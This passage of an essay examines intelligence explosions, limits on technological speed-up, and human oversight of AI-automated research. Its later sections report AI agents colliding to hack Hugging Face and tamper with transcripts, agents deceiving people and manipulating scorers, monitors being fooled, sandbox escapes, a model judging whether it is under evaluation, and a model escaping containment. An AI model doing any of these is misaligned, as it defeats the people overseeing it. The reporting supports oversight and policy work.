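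Their evidence about AI comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and several ordinary ones, then used another AI model to look for signs of conversation in the reasoning each model wrote out. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to switch to another point of view. These figures take into account that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more.

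To test whether conversation helps, the researchers found a pattern of activity inside a smaller model that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent.

In another experiment, they rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format, but it still began to produce more questions and disagreements. Training first on dialogues also helped more than training first on monologues about the same problems. After 150 further steps of training, one model that had started with dialogues got 40 per cent of the puzzles right, while the version that had started with monologues got about 18 per cent.

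The experiment with "Oh!" is hard to interpret because strengthening that pattern also made the model check its results much more often, so surprise may help simply by prompting those checks. Randomly chosen conversational patterns helped only about 4 percentage points more than random patterns unrelated to conversation. The training experiments are better evidence that dialogue is useful, but they used very small models and simple tasks.

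Even if debate is essential to good reasoning, these results show that one model can supply both sides of it. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether such text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. In either case, a machine that can debate itself depends less on human society, which weakens the hope that the social nature of intelligence will keep machines dependent on people.

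Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to grow "like a city", out of billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem would make copies of itself, give each one part of the work, and combine the results. Evans and colleagues want developers to put as much effort into institutions for these agents as into the agents themselves.

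### Societies of copies

A society of AI systems could have advantages that no human society has. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel describes a company whose managers and workers are all AI. Training an excellent engineer would be expensive, but the company could spread the cost over thousands of equally skilled copies. It could copy whole teams that work well together. It could also try different versions of a department and copy the best one, which is very hard for human companies because their culture depends on particular people.

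The copies might also share what they learn. A thousand people can form 499,500 pairs, so keeping everyone informed takes a lot of meetings. With a thousand copies, each could send what it learns to one central model, which would learn from all of them and send out an updated version. Chollet's claim that smarter parts are harder to coordinate would then be much weaker.

Copying a model is already easy because it is a set of files, but this kind of merging is more speculative. Patel was only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such companies would work.

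Copies also share blind spots. If three independent reviewers each miss a tenth of all errors, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. Three identical copies might all miss the same tenth. A company could train different models or give its copies different jobs, but it would have to do so deliberately, and this might make sharing harder.

AI agents have already organised themselves, crudely and without anyone asking them to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Running a research laboratory would take far more than this, but the incident shows that agents can form a working group without people in it.

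### If most of the researchers are AI

Evans and colleagues insist that people will remain part of these societies, but they give little reason to think that companies will keep people in the research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. But one professor expected people to become the bottleneck once AI could carry out whole research projects, and expected companies to then try to remove them "by all means".

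A research organisation made up mostly of AI would meet most of Chollet's conditions for intelligence. It would have tools, a division of labour and a shared store of knowledge, so his doubts about a brain in isolation wouldn't apply. It could produce an intelligence explosion even if no single model could do so alone. Yudkowsky argued in the MIRI reply that it matters little whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, provided it pursues its goals coherently.

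Chollet's point about bottlenecks still holds, because the organisation would need chips and experiments. Jordan's point about local and private knowledge also holds, though such knowledge matters more for running hospitals or farms than for writing training code. Patel accepts a version of Jordan's point, arguing that a company's internal plans need an outside check, such as profit and loss, because a very large company could otherwise lose touch with what its customers want.

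The claim that the future will be plural is only partly right. Evans and colleagues want AI systems with different values to check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software. Millions of agents wouldn't provide that check if they were all copies of the same model with the same flaws.

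## Would faster AI progress speed up the rest of technology?

Most researchers now use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration of AI progress alone. Better AI would also help develop medicine, energy, materials and weapons, but that work includes steps that happen outside a computer. Doctors have to watch patients for side effects, engineers have to build power stations and connect them to the grid, and chemists have to make a new material before they can find out whether it cracks. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that is superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulations all take time.

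### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the slow part of a job limits how much you gain by speeding up the rest. Suppose a share f of the time goes on work that becomes s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 19 days, about 5.3 times as fast as before. If AI can help with only half the work, the project still takes at least 50 days, so it can't go more than twice as fast however good the AI gets.

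| Share of the work that speeds up | That share 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The law describes how long one project takes, but people often misapply it to how many projects succeed each year. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a new drug needs five years of laboratory work and then seven years of trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast, the drug arrives after 7.5 years instead of 12, which is only 1.6 times as fast. But AI might also pick better drugs to test. If one drug in ten passes its trials today and AI raises that to one in two, the same number of trials yields five times as many drugs, though each still takes 7.5 years. A slow step therefore delays the first results, but it limits the eventual number of results much less.

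### The case for a century in a decade

The best-known argument for a broad acceleration is in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI will more likely than not bring a century of technological progress in ten years or less. To convey the speed, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. People would first walk on the Moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

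The argument starts with how much thinking AI systems can do in total. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 500-fold in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, while the human research workforce grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as growing 600 times faster, comparing a yearly rise of 2,400 per cent with one of 4 per cent. Comparing doubling times instead gives a ratio of about 80, which is still large. They expect AI's research effort to match humanity's within two decades, after which AI's growth would determine how fast total research effort grows.

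They then calculate how much research it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. Using an equation like Jones's, in which ideas get harder to find, they conclude that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the ten years, or roughly double every year. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1 in Jones's equation), progress depends only on the total amount of research done. A century in which effort grows by 4 per cent a year adds up to about 1,260 years of research at today's level. To fit that into ten years, effort has to nearly double every year and reach about 850 times its starting level.

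Their conservative scenario has far more than that. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers and that AI doesn't speed up progress in its own software, yet AI research effort still rises ten-millionfold in a decade. They equate this to more than three hundred years of progress. Even allowing for duplicated work, with λ at 0.5, the same increase would still produce roughly 220 years' worth. So the forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but it does require AI that can do almost all the thinking involved in research, and a further decade of growth in efficiency and computing power.

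The argument is much weaker on the parts of research other than thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that research also needs experiments and equipment, so they suppose that research effort would have to rise ten times further, to 10,000-fold. That works only if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Where it can't, extra thinking eventually adds nothing, and the steps that AI can't shorten limit the overall speed (Amdahl's law). For technology to move ten times as fast, those steps could take up at most a tenth of the present time, even if everything else became instant. If they took up a twentieth, everything else would have to go 19 times as fast.

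Their first main reply is that people would get far more out of each experiment if they could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought designing it. Their second is that AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and make it worth building many more laboratories, which robots might eventually run. These replies are plausible for a good deal of chemistry and biology, but nobody has measured how much such changes would help.

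The other reply is that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. But most people who heard the forecast would feel misled if a decade brought centuries of progress in mathematics and no new medicines, even if that averaged out to a hundred years on some scale. Averaging also requires deciding how much weight to give each field, just as any single score for intelligence requires weighting different abilities.

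### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They divide the route from laboratory to society into invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption (people and businesses choosing to use the products), and argue that each has its own speed limit. A company that invents twice as fast may still have to wait for hospitals to retrain their staff.

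*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives air traffic control as an example of a very stubborn limit. It still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Better technology has existed for a long time, but it is hard to reform institutions and get many parties to act together.

This rests on a distinction between capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which conflates the two. Patel (2026) notes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin's power came mostly from an office, a party and a police force. Similarly, an AI system that designs an excellent reactor can't get it built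 unless somebody supplies land, money and a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, where no amount of self-improvement can remove them, and that they should stay there.

Institutions can slow technology down by withholding permission or money. This seems true of reactors and hospitals, but much less true of inventions that their inventors can use directly, with little need for either. A criminal who finds a new way into a bank's computers doesn't need the bank to adopt it, and an AI company can start using a better research assistant the same week.

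The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects could arrive gradually and still be unlike those of any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption supports their forecast of gradual change better than it supports their comparison of AI with electricity.

Their position has moved a little. In the 2025 guide, they said that recursive self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome the outside obstacles. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that finding a bottleneck should be the start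 of the analysis. If clinical trials delay new medicines, the next question is how to make testing faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to remove needless bureaucracy in advance. Both sides now agree that some steps are slow and that people could shorten them, but they disagree about how quickly that will happen.

### Discoveries so far

In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for an acceleration by comparing public records of discoveries from 2026 with those from earlier years in three areas.

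Computer security had sped up most. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. Some of the rise may reflect higher spending on searching for them. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew by 10 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 per cent for all disclosures, though attacks often come months after disclosure.

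Mathematics had sped up somewhat, but METR found this harder to measure. Researchers posted 377 new combinatorics papers in January 2026 and 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more mathematical progress. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers don't contain more results than before, and that errors in theorems haven't become rarer since 2022. METR therefore also checked five well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped settle three of the listed problems in 2026.

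One of the three was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps built from polynomials. According to the conjecture, if a certain quantity calculated from a map's derivatives is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. A counterexample is a set of formulas, which you can check by calculating the quantity and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample found with Claude Fable is extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

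METR's third area was algorithms, such as methods for training a small language model quickly or playing chess on fixed hardware. None of the seven records it collected showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. This lack of acceleration is a problem for the theory that AI speeds up progress on whatever a computer can check, because a computer can score nearly all of these problems. METR calls the result a puzzle and suggests several explanations, including that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret.

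One of the seven records, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since been settled. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. METR noted in August that six improvements since 2010, all made by people, had lowered the best upper bound by only 0.0024, to about 2.37. In October, OpenAI published a faster method that lowered the bound to 9/4. On 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. OpenAI formalised that result in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. In the same month, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about prime numbers. These results came within four months of METR's August findings, which therefore did not mark a limit on AI.

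These discoveries don't all lead to technology soon. The new exponent describes what happens as tables grow without limit, so it doesn't by itself make any existing computer faster. Somebody would have to turn the method into a program that runs faster than current ones on tables of the sizes people use.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Software should move quickly from idea to product, since it needs no factories or clinical trials. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which summarises the results, AI tools including autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

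According to Huxiu's *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, the estimated elasticity of substitution between AI's coding and the human work that comes after it is 0.25. This makes the two strong complements. If we apply the formula that Whitfill and Wu used for researchers and computing power, and give coding and human work equal weight, 2.8 times as much coding raises output by 24 per cent, and unlimited coding would raise it by only 26 per cent. The weights are arbitrary, but the result is close to what happened to releases.

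Much of the delay seems to come from checking work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 companies and found that after AI agents arrived, people took longer to review code, sent more of it back and wrote more comments. Demand didn't keep up either. Huxiu reports that AI led to more new apps in several app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow.

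Counting releases doesn't measure their quality, and companies may also have AI do the reviewing, which would loosen the limit. These findings don't directly test MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, because the decade they forecast begins only when AI's research effort matches humanity's. But the findings show that Amdahl's law applies strongly even in an industry with almost no physical steps.

### Medicine and the laboratory

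AI has already greatly sped up one step in medical research. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite AlphaFold's predictions of more than 200 million protein structures, which were in some ways equivalent to millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. Drug development hasn't sped up as much, because finding a protein's shape is an early step, and companies still have to find a drug that works on the protein and test that drug in people.

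Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes three uses of AI in laboratories today. Scientists have trained models on their data for decades, and this is now routine. AI that helps them read papers, design experiments and analyse results spread considerably in 2025. Systems that make discoveries with little human guidance are gaining ground but are less mature. Only these systems could give laboratory science the sort of research workforce that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, and the time cells take to grow would still limit how fast experiments could go.

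Kapoor and colleagues expect that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but they identify clinical trials as the bottleneck. Trials take time partly for biological reasons. Without a reliable substitute for waiting, it takes five years to learn whether a drug is safe over five years. Other delays come from rules that governments could change without AI. In 2020, the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings may partly explain the delay.

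### Which technologies would move first?

AI would probably speed up a field sooner if more of its work happens on a computer and people can use the results quickly. Attacks on software, defences against them, cryptography and mathematics come first, and are already speeding up. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training have asked its Mythos Preview model to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a working attack by morning. Designs that existing factories can make, such as new chips or better control software for drones, would probably come next. In materials science and biology, promising candidates would accumulate much faster than anyone could test them. Power stations, widely used medicines and weapons that need new production lines would come last.

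Robots could change this order. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that machines able to build factories and more machines would eventually cause an "industrial explosion", but they think it would start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first of these machines.

Weapons are spread across the whole range, which is one reason the order matters for safety. An attacker can use a cyberweapon the day it is finished, while an air force may wait years for a new aircraft. Defences are spread out too, and they may not speed up together with the threats they are for. In computer security, Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, they point out, AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. (How the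 order of inventions could turn technology against people comes up in a later section.)

Without reform, governments would be the last to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the American side would have chosen a different and much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

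## Can people still oversee research that machines carry out?

AI companies are likely to face the oversight problem first, because they let AI do so much of their own research. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. People can still check AI-written code, so the share of research that AI finishes with only high-level human supervision is a better guide to oversight. At Anthropic, that share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent by August.

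The company reported the figure itself, and "high-level" could mean that a supervisor sets a goal and reads a one-page summary, or that they read the plan and ask to see the raw results. The other 74 per cent may also include most of the important decisions. Still, a rise that large in five months leaves a company little time to change how it checks the work.

### How automation weakens oversight

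The most obvious problem is volume. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 changes to its training code each week, and its staff have time to read 100 of them, picked at random. If an AI system makes one harmful change, they have a 10 per cent chance of reading it. If it makes 20, the chance that they read at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If AI raises the output to 10,000 changes a week and staff can still read only 100, the chances fall to 1 per cent for a single harmful change and 18 per cent for 20. Spot checks are therefore fairly good at finding repeated harmful behaviour, but they can easily miss a rare action that does a lot of damage.

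Reviewers also have to be able to recognise a harmful change. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less AI research, they will lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. The loss of expertise is plausible, but they don't measure it, and it would probably happen slowly. Today's senior researchers learned by doing the work themselves and won't forget it in a year. If AI progress accelerated sharply, the volume of work could overwhelm them long before their skills faded.

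Companies deal with the volume partly by having AI read it. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, developers now typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment in which agents attempted a second task alongside an ordinary one, and another model tried to flag the agents that were doing so. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models.

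That dependence makes fast progress a problem for oversight. Anthropic's internal capability index used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29. If the company finished a new model every four months, the gap between each model and the last would grow from about 5 points to almost 10. An older model that people know and trust would then have to monitor a newer one further ahead of it, and tests of the older model would be a poorer guide to the newer one. The company could keep the gaps small by finishing models more often, but it would then have less time to test each one.

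Evaluators already have trouble measuring the limits of what AI models can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that conclusion partly on information from Anthropic.

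Faults could also pass from one generation of AI systems to the next. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could "poison" the development of its successors. People would have the best chance of noticing this in the first generation, before newer models took over the checking.

### What METR found inside four companies

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. METR studied whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

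METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a very small rogue deployment. It also found that they couldn't have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

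When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The agents were also much worse at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at software projects whose results are easy to check.

METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Unlike a person, the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard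 tasks, so METR thought that monitoring this reasoning would probably work, and that it would be very hard for current models to fool the monitors.

Safeguards can also fail through human carelessness, without a superhuman adversary. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against helping to build biological weapons didn't cover those chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

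### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the AI hosting company, going far beyond what METR had described in May. OpenAI had set them cybersecurity tests to take separately, but they worked together through their message board to get at Hugging Face's private information. Chan and colleagues add that the agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work.

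OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for a total of six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report.

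*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents kept working together after finding the test answers, and tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it. This fits METR's earlier finding that agents misbehave to do well on a task rather than to gain power. That offers little reassurance, because an agent that only pursues a high score still has a reason to interfere with whoever is checking it.

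As in ordinary oversight, the investigators had too much material to read. The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files, as well as 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning. Three people working ten hours a day for six days, spending one minute on each message or file, would get through about 15 per cent of them and none of the transcripts.

So the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that they don't believe this agent deceived them but can't confirm that it didn't. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The investigators also concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said its staff saw agents taking unexpected actions and breaking out of test environments as early as May.

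METR has since called for deeper investigations into why agents behave like this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators would need to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Cotra thinks relying on stronger test environments alone is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

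### Is the reasoning still there to read?

METR's reassurance in May depended on models writing down their reasoning. By December, AISI had evidence that this was becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch an AI system misbehaving. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

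One test used mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing out any steps. Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. That is a large increase, but research projects take days or weeks, and the test gives no evidence that models can do those without writing anything down.

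A model could also leave something out of the reasoning it writes. When AISI told models to omit particular content, recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without explicit instructions.

AISI also asked models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an agent can do. The monitor could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64 per cent of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs there.

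The 45 per cent is less alarming as a measure of practical risk because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, scored a lower 32 per cent. But older models did much worse on a similar test, so the rise still suggests that monitors that check only actions are becoming less effective.

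Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. AISI found that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. Testers can then learn less from a good result about what the model would do if it thought the work was real. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

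### Could AI do the safety research as well?

AI systems that produce too much research for people to read could also help make that research safer. If AI sped up oversight work as much as everything else, a safety method that used to take two years might arrive in one, at the same time as the more dangerous models. People could also skip reading much of the work when its results are easy to check. For example, mathematicians could verify Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without following how the model found it.

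There is some evidence that AI can do safety research. Chan and colleagues cite *Automated weak-to-strong researcher*, an April 2026 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, as a case in which AI systems working autonomously beat human experts on an AI safety problem. The problem is how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, which people will have to do if AI becomes more capable than they are.

Researchers usually study this with two AI models. The weaker one labels a set of examples and makes some mistakes, and the stronger one trains on those labels. The question is how much of the stronger model's ability survives the bad teaching. Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the strong one would get 90 per cent right if it trained on correct labels. If it gets 75 per cent after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap:

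(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

A research agent can try a training method, calculate this number, and try again. The problem therefore suits today's AI, which is best at work with a clear score. But success on it would establish only so much, because the experimenters know the right answers and can tell whether a method has worked, while people supervising a superhuman system might not have those answers. An agent could also find a method that raises the score on these examples but fails on others, and people would have to judge whether that had happened.

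Much of alignment research is harder to score. Someone who changes a training method to make a model more honest has to find out whether it became more honest or only better at passing honesty tests. If AI speeds up the measurable parts of research most, safety work could fall behind even while AI is helping with it. So one good result on a measurable problem is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether AI can solve the problem of overseeing AI.

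### How firm are the brakes?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the old pace. In August 2026 Anthropic said it hadn't reached that pace. On 10 November, in an amended S-1 filing (a document companies file before selling shares to the public), it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

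Counting expected progress is the cautious way to use a threshold, since it leaves some time to prepare. But the announcement may still have been late, because METR thinks the models of 15 July, almost four months earlier, had plausibly crossed the threshold already. At twice the old pace, four months bring as much progress as eight used to. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February report, METR had also complained that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it automated all of it.

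Anthropic decides when it has crossed its own threshold, and outsiders can check that decision only as far as Anthropic lets them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on that report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Anthropic did make extensive use of its right to redact METR's later assessment of acceleration.

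OpenAI has twice stopped some of its work. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of ability at cyberattacks.

The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and it took about two and a half hours more for someone to end the run by hand. OpenAI suspended training,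 evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a new training run instead of continuing with the model involved, which was probably expensive and suggests the pause was more than symbolic.

OpenAI has since tried to fix what went wrong. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, and in September up to 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert. Being able to halt a model quickly therefore helps only if the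 automatic detection works too.

OpenAI also wants developers to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. Industries such as aviation use safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". That is honest about how far off they are, but an aspiration, unlike a test, has no clear standard for failure.

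AISI applied a firmer rule to itself after agents in one of its evaluations took action against real people. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and named three changes it had to make before resuming them, including real-time monitoring. It made the changes and restarted most of its testing around the end of September. Waiting is easier for AISI, though, because it has no rival about to launch a competing product.

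The main weakness of voluntary pauses is that a company that stops alone loses ground to competitors that don't. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman discussed coordinating a pause with rival companies, but that agreement may be hard to reach. Such an agreement may also be legally risky. TechSpot reports that calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

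Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to be able to see and, if necessary, restrain automated AI research. They propose that companies report standard figures to governments and outside auditors, such as how much of the research AI produces, how they divide computing power between experiments and AI researchers, and what incidents their internal systems cause. They say existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. Governments could also require outside tests before companies use a new system internally, or place inspectors in the companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power stations. Permanent on-site inspectors would depend less on a company's goodwill than METR did.

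Governments could slow development by making further work conditional on adequate monitoring, or by limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period. They could also prepare ways to pause particular workloads in data centres and to verify that other countries are keeping to an agreement. Chan and colleagues want much of this ready in advance, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun. They also want governments to respond faster, plan for emergencies such as a loss of control, and protect existing checks on power.

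A limit on how fast capabilities may rise would most directly address large jumps between generations of models, but it would be hard to enforce. Regulators would have to measure each new model's capabilities, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could also abuse the power to impose such limits, for example by slowing every company except one it favoured.

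## How could AI turn technological progress against human interests?

If people lost oversight of research, something else would determine which technologies appeared and in what order. This would redirect technology if the results differed from what people would choose when informed and in control. Technology already follows informed choice only loosely. Drug companies neglect diseases whose sufferers can't pay, and rival armies buy weapons that both countries would be safer without. To turn progress against human interests, AI would therefore have to widen the gap between the technology people get and the technology they would choose, or make that gap harder to close.

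"Human interests" also covers several things. Extinction would be bad for almost everyone, but a surveillance network can be bad for a country and good for its dictator. People could grow richer every year while losing any say over what the economy is for. Some of these outcomes don't require an AI system that works against its makers. Technology could also harm human interests if dangerous inventions arrived before the protection against them, if institutions no longer needed people, or if a small group used AI research for its own ends.

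### An AI system with the wrong aims

An AI system that ran a company's research could quietly redirect that research. It might give low priority to experiments that would expose its own faults, or train its successors to share its aims. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could let a single misaligned system deliberately corrupt all the AI that came after it.

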